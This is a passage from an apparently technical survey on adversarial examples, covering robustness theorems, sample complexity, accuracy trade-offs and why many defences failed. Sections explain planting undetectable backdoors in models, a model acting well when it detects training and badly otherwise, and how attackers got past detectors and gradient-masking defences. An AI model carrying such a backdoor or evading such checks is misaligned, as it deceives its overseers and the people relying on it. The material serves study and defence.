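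The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of all inputs lie further than $b$ from every error, and call this set $S$. Because $S$ contains at least half of the inputs, at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of all inputs lies further than $b$ from $S$. Errors make up a larger share than $\alpha(b)$, so some error lies within $b$ of $S$, which contradicts the definition of $S$. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within $b$ of an error, and all but at most a share $\alpha(b')$ lie within $b + b'$ of one.

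This covers, for example, inputs with $n$ independent coordinates of any kind, where distance is the number of coordinates changed. The share of inputs within $b$ changes of an error set of probability $\mu$ is at least $1 - e^{-b^2/n}/\mu$. Suppose a spam filter looks at 10,000 yes-or-no features and errs on 1% of emails. If the features were independent, at least 99% of emails would be within 304 changes of an error, or about 3% of the features. With only 100 features, the same formula gives 31 changes, or 31% of the features, which is not a small change. The features of real emails also aren't independent, because some words tend to appear together.

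Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely than not to be concentrated in this way, but they leave open whether the space of images is. Their theorem proves only that failing inputs exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time if the coordinates are independent and the error rate is not negligible.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make assumptions that fit photographs more closely. They assume that a generator turns a vector $z$ of $d$ independent normal variables into a picture, as many image-generating networks do, and that moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then more than 80% of pictures lie within $2L$ of one that the classifier labels differently. After rescaling,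 a typical picture has length at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the change is small relative to the picture's length when $d$ is large and $L$ is not.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. Their pictures are points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and their assumption is that no class is too tightly packed. Let $U$ be the peak density of a class, where $U = 1$ means that the class is spread evenly over the cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is misclassified, or is within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

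$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 99.97%, in a cube whose diagonal has length $\sqrt{n}$.

The guarantee is much weaker when the limit is on the change to each pixel, which is the threat model most papers study. For limits below 1, the formula becomes useless when $n$ is large. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version for classes that take up very little of the cube. But they report that some sets nearly match the weak bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

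### When the correct label changes too

The theorems of Fawzi and Shafahi do not require the classifier to make any errors, which should raise suspicion. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example, and Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. Under both definitions, a change that crosses the true boundary between two classes produces an adversarial example, so even a perfect classifier can have them, as in the earlier example with strings of bits.

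The theorems about spheres and general concentrated spaces use the error-region definition, and they apply only to classifiers that make errors. The other group of theorems also covers perfect classifiers, but the changes it describes may turn an input of one class into a true member of another.

If classes are well separated, changes of the second kind cannot happen. Suppose any two natural pictures with different correct labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest natural picture. Let $x'$ be an altered version of a natural picture $x$, within $\varepsilon$ of it. Every picture of another class is more than $2\varepsilon$ from $x$, and so more than $\varepsilon$ from $x'$. Since $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$, the nearest picture to $x'$ has the same label as $x$. The classifier therefore makes no errors within $\varepsilon$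 of any natural picture. Building it requires every natural picture and its label, so this proves that a robust classifier exists but leaves open whether anyone can learn one.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to build a robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest sample. Its method links any two points that are closer than a little over $\sqrt{2}$. In high dimensions, random points on the inner sphere are almost all about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so they link to one another, while points on the outer sphere are further apart and stay isolated. Small changes to a new point do not alter this pattern, so the classifier is nearly perfect on altered points as well as ordinary ones.

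Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed". Every problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

### Are real pictures concentrated?

Unlike even noise, natural pictures are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. This makes the peak density $U$ enormous. If a class used only half of each pixel's range, in pictures with 3,072 coordinates, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would give no guarantee for $\varepsilon$ below about 18.4. Two random points in the cube are only about 22.6 apart. In experiments on pictures of this size, the usual limit of 8/255 per coordinate allows a total change of at most 1.74.

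Shafahi and colleagues show that adding pixels does not by itself make pictures more vulnerable. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. If the blocks are $b$ pixels wide, every distance grows by a factor of $b$, and so does the smallest change that defeats all classifiers, so that change stays the same relative to the size of the picture. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two datasets have almost the same number of coordinates (3,136 and 3,072), but classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the space.

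A more direct test is to look for an error set that is far from most pictures. Gilmer and colleagues built one for MNIST by cutting off the 1% of digits that lie furthest along the direction in which digits vary most. The average digit is 6.59 away from this set. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average digit was only 1.3 away from an error. So the geometry of the data allows errors about five times as far away as the network's were.

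They also cut along a direction in which digits hardly vary. The resulting error set contained only 0.01% of digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084. In the Gaussian example every direction had the same spread, so the direction of the half-space did not matter. Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so one error set can be a hundred times rarer than another and still be nearly eighty times closer.

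Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For a given error rate and perturbation size, they search for a set that contains at least that share of the pictures and has as few other pictures as possible within that distance. When the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the candidate sets are everything outside a collection of boxes. Under stated conditions, the estimate converges to the true concentration as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together. In most settings, they found a large gap between the best models' robust error and the limit that concentration imposes. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

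The measurement shows that a less exposed error set could exist, but its designers acknowledge that there may be no learning algorithm that can find a classifier with that error set. Two follow-ups refine the search. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces as candidate error sets, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the candidates by how uncertain their labels are.

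Classifiers of generated pictures also fall short of the theoretical limit on robustness. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that, for at least a quarter of CIFAR-10-like pictures, a change of 10% of the picture's typical length must be enough to alter any classifier's output. A change of about 0.02% was enough for two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one, which is still fifty times below the limit. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the limit too high, which may explain some of the gap.

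### Errors in random noise

The Gaussian argument has a use that does not depend on how photographs are distributed, because a tester can supply the Gaussian distribution. Take one picture and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. If the model fails on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and the boundary of the error set near the picture is roughly flat, then the nearest failure is at distance

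$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For a picture with 150,528 coordinates, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, this comes to 0.23. The noise has a length of about 39, so a model that is right on 99% of heavily noisy copies can still fail after a change less than a hundredth as long. Ford, Gilmer and others made this link in their 2019 paper "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise".

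If the boundary isn't flat, at least half of the noisy copies still lie within $d$ of a failure, but the clean picture may not. For example, if the model failed only on the 1% of copies with the longest noise, the nearest failure would be about 39 away from the clean picture. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence from real image models that the distance to the boundary goes together with performance in visible noise, though they present the connection as a possibility.

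If the relation holds, it is enough to explain why a model that makes errors in noise also has adversarial examples. It also makes them hard to remove by reducing errors in noise, because doubling the distance in the example would require the error rate to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input, relies on the same geometry.

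### Do people show that robust vision is possible?

A small change to a photograph of a dog can make a network classify it as an airplane, even though people still see a dog. This seems to show that a classifier can do well on photographs without failing on inputs close to them.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem covers any classifier, including human vision. Either small changes to photographs exist that would fool people as well, or photographs do not come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. With the 100 latent dimensions in their experiments, the theorem's limits on robustness are loose enough that human robustness would not contradict them.

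Nobody knows whether people have the same weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but they qualify this: "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". An attacker finds a network's failures by following its gradients, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system. Random changes of the same size almost never point in the worst direction, as the linear classifier showed, so the lack of known examples for people is weak evidence that none exist. Fawzi and colleagues note that many papers assume people need large changes to be fooled, and they cite work that questions this.

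Scoring is also a problem, because people decide the correct labels for everyday categories and so, as a group, can hardly be wrong. But if people see the same dog before and after a change to the input, the correct label has not changed, and a network that changes its answer has made an error.

### Why trained networks are more fragile than they have to be

The theorems allow image classifiers to be much more robust than the ones people have trained, so something about training must account for part of the fragility. For the enlarged digits, the limit on robustness scales exactly with the size of the picture, yet Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary training produced far more fragile classifiers for the larger pictures. With adversarial training, robustness scaled in line with the limit. They suspect that these classifiers were close to the limit, but the scaling alone doesn't show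 that, because a training method that fell short by the same proportion at every size would produce the same pattern.

One cause is that training minimises the average loss and does not directly limit the worst-case loss. Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution to the two-sphere problem and continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

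Maximising average accuracy also favours faint patterns, such as those that the network in the experiment by Ilyas and others learned from pictures with apparently wrong labels. Suppose a faint pattern has strength $+0.1$ in cats and $-0.1$ in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a visible one has strength $+5$ and $-5$, with a standard deviation of 5. Alone, the faint pattern gives an error rate of 2.3% and the visible one 16%. If the two vary independently, the most accurate linear rule weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which is 40 for the faint pattern and 0.2 for the visible one. A typical cat then scores $40 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 5$, and lowering the faint pattern by just over 0.125 makes the rule classify it as a dog. The rule is fragile because a small change can reverse the most informative pattern, even though training has worked correctly and the rule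 is the best one for inputs from $P$.

Salvatore and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete and propose a geometric one. For each class, they consider all inputs that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, and they estimate how many dimensions this set has. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. One of their measures is the participation ratio, computed from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

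$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is $k$.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and no robustness, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for the natural pictures in each class it was about 10. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a standard network reached over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave over 135,000, and the result was the same when the text was a meaningless string of letters. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people exponential misalignment.

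They explain adversarial examples by arguing that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every point. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a set of $d$ dimensions, in a space of $D$, is at least about $(D-d)/6$. With $D = 3{,}072$, this bound is roughly 500 for a set with few dimensions, and the full distance shrinks to about 50 when the set has all 3,072.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes that lay further from random points, but even in the most robust, the classes had about 250 dimensions. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a few classes in the best networks, with ratios between roughly 80 and 140, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

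These measurements are less independent than they seem, because a network's fragility may explain both the high dimension and the short distance. If a network is fragile, the search has to change a noise picture only slightly before the network becomes confident, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which has a participation ratio near the maximum. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares everything a network would accept with only the photographs that somebody actually took. A person would accept many other pictures as a cat, such as the same photographs with faint noise added.

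The distances are more reliable. When Salvatore and colleagues started from natural pictures instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter, but the order of the networks by distance stayed the same. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce dimension, so the correlation does not show whether reducing it would make a network robust.

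## If a robust classifier exists, can it be learned and checked?

For photographs, the known theorems leave room for classifiers far more robust than the ones people have trained, but someone still has to find one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known learning algorithm produces vulnerable classifiers:

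- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The concentration theorems concern the first explanation. Most of the theory of robust learning concerns data and computation.

### How many examples robust learning takes

Suppose a learner has a list of $N$ candidate classifiers, one of which has zero robust error. The learner draws $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and discards every candidate that misclassifies any of them under some allowed change. A candidate with robust error above $\delta$ survives with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n$, so the chance that any such candidate survives is at most $N(1-\delta)^n$. For $N = 2^{1000}$ and $\delta = 1\%$, about 70,000 examples are enough to bring this chance below 1%. Doubling $N$ increases the number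 of examples needed by only about 70.

Bubeck and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the best candidate to make some errors and covers infinite families of distributions, such as those that generator networks produce. They see the result as evidence against the explanation that robust learning needs too much data.

Robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is $y\theta$ plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$.

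Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$, and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying a single training example by its label gives a noisy copy of $\theta$, which the learner can use as the weights of a linear classifier. The signal adds up over 10,000 coordinates while the noise mostly cancels, so the error rate is below 0.1%. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4 instead of 1. An attacker who changes each input coordinate by 0.5 can therefore move the score by about 20,000, twice the typical score of 10,000. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the average absolute weight falls to about 1.2 and the attack moves the score by only 5,800, which is almost never enough to change the prediction.

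One example is enough for ordinary learning in this model if $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. For robustness to changes of size $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough, unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half, no better than giving every input the same label. The proof applies one fixed shift to all inputs of a class, so this lower bound holds even if the attacker never adapts to the classifier.

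For a picture with 150,528 coordinates, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, which is a large factor but not a prohibitive one. The factor also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any small change and needs no more examples than ordinary learning. They suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, an adversarially trained network from 2018 withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones.

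Some of the extra data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one for ordinary accuracy and one for whether the output stays constant under allowed changes. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and in the paper's experiments unlabelled images improved robustness on both digits and photographs.

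### Why the learner may have to leave the class

Learning theorists usually want a guarantee that holds for every distribution $P$. They measure the richness of a class of rules by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given two suitable points, an interval can contain both, either one, or neither, but given three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from a limited number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and if some rule in the class is perfect, the learner can pick any rule in the class that fits the examples.

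That recipe can fail for robust learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, using a class of VC dimension 1. If a learner must output a rule from this class, then for any number of examples there is some $P$ on which it fails, even though the class contains a rule with zero robust error on that $P$.

Their construction uses rules that are each wrong at a few points, close enough to some ordinary inputs for an attacker to reach. No two rules share a mistake. After seeing some of the inputs, the learner can discard every rule with a mistake near those, but the rule it chooses may still have mistakes near inputs it has not seen. A majority vote among three such rules is always right, because at most one of them is wrong at any point, but the vote may not belong to the class.

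A learner that may output such combinations is called improper. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any class of finite VC dimension and any perturbation sets, some improper learner comes as close as desired to the robust error of the best rule in the class. But the number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 100, that could mean about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, examples, so the theorem shows that learning is possible, but not that it is practical.

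### When the attacker can flip a few bits

Montasser and colleagues compare a classifier's output on the altered input with the original input's label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the error-region definition, which compares the output with the altered input's correct label, and reaches much more pessimistic conclusions.

Suppose inputs are strings of $n$ bits and the correct label is either the first bit or the second, but the learner does not know which. If the two bits are always equal under $P$, no number of examples will reveal the correct rule. An attacker who flips one of them makes the two rules disagree, so any function the learner outputs has a robust error of at least 50% under one of the rules. This is the same two-labelling argument, but the disputed inputs are now only one bit away from ordinary ones. Gourdeau and colleagues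 extend it to every nontrivial class of rules. They show that if $P$ can be any distribution and the number of examples is at most polynomial in $n$, an attacker who can flip one bit can prevent robust learning.

That result might depend on the contrived $P$, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied the uniform distribution, in which every bit is an independent coin toss. The rules to be learned are monotone conjunctions, which output "yes" when every bit on some list is 1 and are among the easiest rules to learn. They prove that monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable if the attacker can flip a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. If that number grows any faster, no polynomial number of examples suffices.

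To see why, take strings of 1,000 bits and two conjunctions that each require a different set of 40 bits to be 1. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, so the learner sees only "no" examples and cannot tell which conjunction is the true one. But a random string already has about half of each conjunction's 40 bits set to 1, so from more than half of all strings, an attacker who can flip 20 bits can satisfy one conjunction and not the other. Any classifier the learner outputs therefore has a robust error above 25% under at least one of the two. The length of the conjunctions matters because much shorter ones would produce some "yes" examples, and the attacker would not have enough flips to satisfy much longer ones.

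A learner that can query the label of any string can identify a conjunction exactly. Learning from random examples fails here because examples drawn from $P$ contain no information about the region the attacker can reach.

### When the obstacle is computation

Seventy thousand examples may be enough to choose among $2^{1000}$ candidates, but nobody can test $2^{1000}$ candidates one by one. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for some tasks there is no efficient shortcut, at least for a broad family of algorithms. They construct a classification task in $d$ dimensions with three properties:

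- A simple linear classifier learns it quickly in the ordinary sense.
- A classifier robust to large changes exists, and a polynomial number of examples determines it.
- Learning a classifier robust to even small changes takes exponentially many steps in the statistical query model.

An algorithm in the statistical query model queries averages over $P$, such as the average of some function of the input and its label, instead of using individual examples. Each answer has a small error. Most known learning algorithms, including gradient descent, fit this description. For the constructed task, an algorithm of this kind needs exponentially many queries even if the answers are exponentially precise.

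Some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, fall outside the model. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for all efficient algorithms but cannot prove it. They note that the only known problems that are exponentially hard in the model but easy outside it involve solving linear equations over finite fields. Gourdeau and colleagues later gave a simpler hardness proof that does not need the model and assumes only that some classes of rules are hard to learn in the ordinary sense. Both results concern tasks designed to be hard, so they show that the computational explanation is possible, but not that recognising photographs is hard in this way.

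### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more errors on ordinary inputs than standard ones do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where no learner can avoid this tradeoff, even with unlimited data. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have mean 0.03 in the direction of the label and standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

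Now let an attacker change every feature by 0.06. That is too little to affect the strong feature, but it reverses the mean of every weak one. A negative input after the attack usually looks exactly like an ordinary positive input whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer. The ordinary input of this kind makes up 5% of positives and the attacked one 95% of negatives, a ratio of 1 to 19. It follows that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$:

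| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the last row.

This example depends on scoring the classifier against the original label. The attacked input is far more typical of the opposite class, so the best guess about its label has changed, and one could hardly call the accurate classifier wrong under the error-region definition. The example applies to photographs only to the extent that people classify them by the strong feature and ignore the weak ones.

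Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumes that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people seem to be one, and looks for another source of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In his first example, each of $n$ features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 features, their sum is typically 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 316, so its sign is almost always correct. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable in this setting, and among unweighted sums, the more accurate ones are less robust. But rounding each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding removes the attack completely without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off here exists only among classifiers that are too simple.

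Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran's second example shows that robustness may sometimes require much more. The label is some function $g$ of a string of bits, and the input contains the string and a faint copy of the label. A standard classifier reads the faint copy and is always right. An attacker can erase the copy, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ itself, which may take exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but a function that is merely too hard for current networks would have the same effect.

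The trade-off also disappears when classes are well separated, since the nearest-picture classifier described earlier is then both accurate and robust. It can even reverse when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full datasets. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for simple models that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and standard classifiers, and worked out when further data begin to narrow it. So a loss of accuracy measured on one dataset is weak evidence that the task itself makes the loss unavoidable.

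### Hardness as a defence

Limits on computation apply to attackers too. Most encryption can be broken in principle but is safe because breaking it would take too long. A classifier might be safe in the same way if its failing inputs exist but are infeasible to find.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can be robust against polynomial-time attackers even when attackers with unlimited computation can fool it. They start from any task with a classifier that rarely errs on ordinary inputs but errs much more often when an attacker can change a limited number of coordinates. From it they build a related task and classifier. An unlimited attacker does about as well as before, but a polynomial-time attacker succeeds hardly more often than the classifier errs on ordinary inputs. The proof assumes that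 secure digital signatures exist. Inputs in the new task carry signatures, and the classifier may reject an input whose signature is invalid. In another version, the classifier must always give a label, and its error rate under attack is still almost zero against polynomial-time attackers, compared with about one half against unlimited ones.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues show that if efficient attackers do worse than attackers with unlimited computation, and $P$ is easy to sample from, then some problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, must be hard to solve even on average.

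Photographs do not come with signatures, and it is an open question whether they can be protected in a similar way. Trained networks do not seem to have this protection by accident, since simple gradient searches quickly find their failures. For inputs with independent coordinates, the earlier result on computational concentration limits how much protection is possible.

### Models that pass every efficient test

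Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two results about whether the bank could notice:

| | Testers who can only query the model | Testers who see all the weights and the training data |
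|---|---|---|
| Which models can hide a backdoor | Any model | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
| Conclusion | No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ | No efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

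For the random-feature networks, the company can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so an audit of the training run would also have to check where those numbers came from.

Suppose a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, the backdoored classifier will have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, and say the reasoning applies to any robust training algorithm that anyone may develop.

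The proof that a backdoor can be undetectable applies to any kind of network if tests only query the model, but only to particular kinds if tests inspect the weights. If an algorithm produced classifiers whose robustness an efficient program could prove from the weights, that program would accept the honest classifier and reject the backdoored one, making the backdoor detectable. The result therefore does not rule out detecting backdoors in models that developers design to be easy to verify. It also concerns a malicious trainer, and does not imply that honest training produces failures this hard to detect.

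The bank can also weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of each input removes all adversarial examples up to a certain size, and loses little accuracy if the task meets certain smoothness assumptions. But the bank must know how large the backdoor's changes are, because a company that knows the size of the noise can plan for larger changes.

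### When a defender can catch the trigger

A defender may find it easier to judge a single input than to certify a whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution $P$ and a function $f$ from some class. After a trigger is drawn at random from $P$, the attacker replaces $f$ with another function from the class that differs from $f$ at the trigger and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

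With unlimited computation, the defender's best winning probability is about $1 - k\,d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $k$ is a constant, and it is never below one half, which guessing achieves. The strategy is to relearn the function. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the defender draws 200,000 inputs from $P$, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. Each sample of this size has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered label, so most samples are clean. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's own output. With enough repetitions, this wins more than 99.8% of the time.

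The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender does not have to learn anything. A tree classifies an input through a series of tests, and the defender can flag any input that needs unusually many. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which include every efficiently computable function on inputs of a fixed length, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide how it works. A concurrent 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and others gives a way to recover accurate answers without detecting the backdoor, for functions close to linear or polynomial.

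The results about Christiano and colleagues' game all assume that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions would be interchangeable and detection would be impossible. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about their motivating case, a model that behaves well when it finds cues that it is in training and badly otherwise. The inputs on which such a model misbehaves need not be random. Relearning may also fail in this case, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the one for decision trees does, and in giving the defender records of how the model was produced. In their hard example, a defender who had the key used to build the altered circuit could easily spot the trigger.

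## Why did so many defences hold only against the attacks they were tested on?

Researchers have tried to train robust image classifiers since 2014, but most of their defences stopped only the attacks they chose for their own tests. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These defences usually made it harder for one kind of search to find inputs that fool the classifier, but those inputs still existed. Adversarial training has remained effective, but only against the kinds of change that the training covers.

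### Training against a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the fast attack described earlier, also proposed defending networks by training them on attacked images with their correct labels. The attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Training on such images cut their network's error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

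That test used the same one-step attack as the training. An attacker can also take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and in 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that one-step training on ImageNet gave little protection against this. "Ensemble Adversarial Training" (Tramèr and others, 2017) explained why. A network does well in one-step training whenever the single step fails to raise the loss. This can happen because the network is robust, or because its loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. One-step attacks computed on a different network, whose gradients were not distorted in this way, then worked better than attacks computed on the defended network itself.

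### Distillation and vanishing gradients

Papernot and others proposed defensive distillation in 2015. A network computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing them by a constant $T$, called the temperature, exponentiating the results, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. Papernot and others trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then ran the second at $T = 1$. In their test, distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

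An ordinary network might express high confidence through a gap of 10 between its top two scores. If $T = 100$ during training, the distilled network needs a gap of 1,000 to express the same confidence. When $T$ is set back to 1 after training, the probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-1000}$, or $10^{-434}$. The gradient of the loss is proportional to this probability, and the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so a computer rounds the gradient to zero and an attack that follows it has no direction in which to change the input. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that an attack on the scores, before their conversion to probabilities, succeeded 100% of the time with or without distillation.

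Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows but doesn't remove the inputs that make the model fail. Biggio and colleagues encountered it by accident in 2013, when their search for such inputs stalled because a neural network's score was nearly flat.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Some groups gave up on classifying attacked images correctly and tried to detect them instead. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors and got past all of them.

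Several of the detectors used a second network trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. This works against an attacker who doesn't know about the second network, but one who does can use its gradients to search for an image that fools both networks at once. Other detectors relied on statistical traces. One used the finding that attacked digits had unusually large components along directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a quirk of the dataset. The border pixels of its handwritten digits are nearly always black, and the attacks had altered them. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

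### Nine defences with hidden gradients

A defence can hide a model's gradient and still leave the model just as easy to attack. For example, the score of the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ moves by 1.0 when an attacker changes each input by 0.01 in the worst direction. If a defender first rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the score becomes constant around almost every point, with sudden jumps in between, so its gradient is zero or does not exist. But if the inputs are spread evenly between the multiples, a change of 0.01 pushes about one in ten of them across a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The score still moves by about $1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$. To find the worst direction, the attacker only has to compute the gradient as if there were no rounding.

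Rounding worked in the examples by Schmidt and Nakkiran because every ordinary value there was $+1$ or $-1$, and a small change could not move a value to a threshold.

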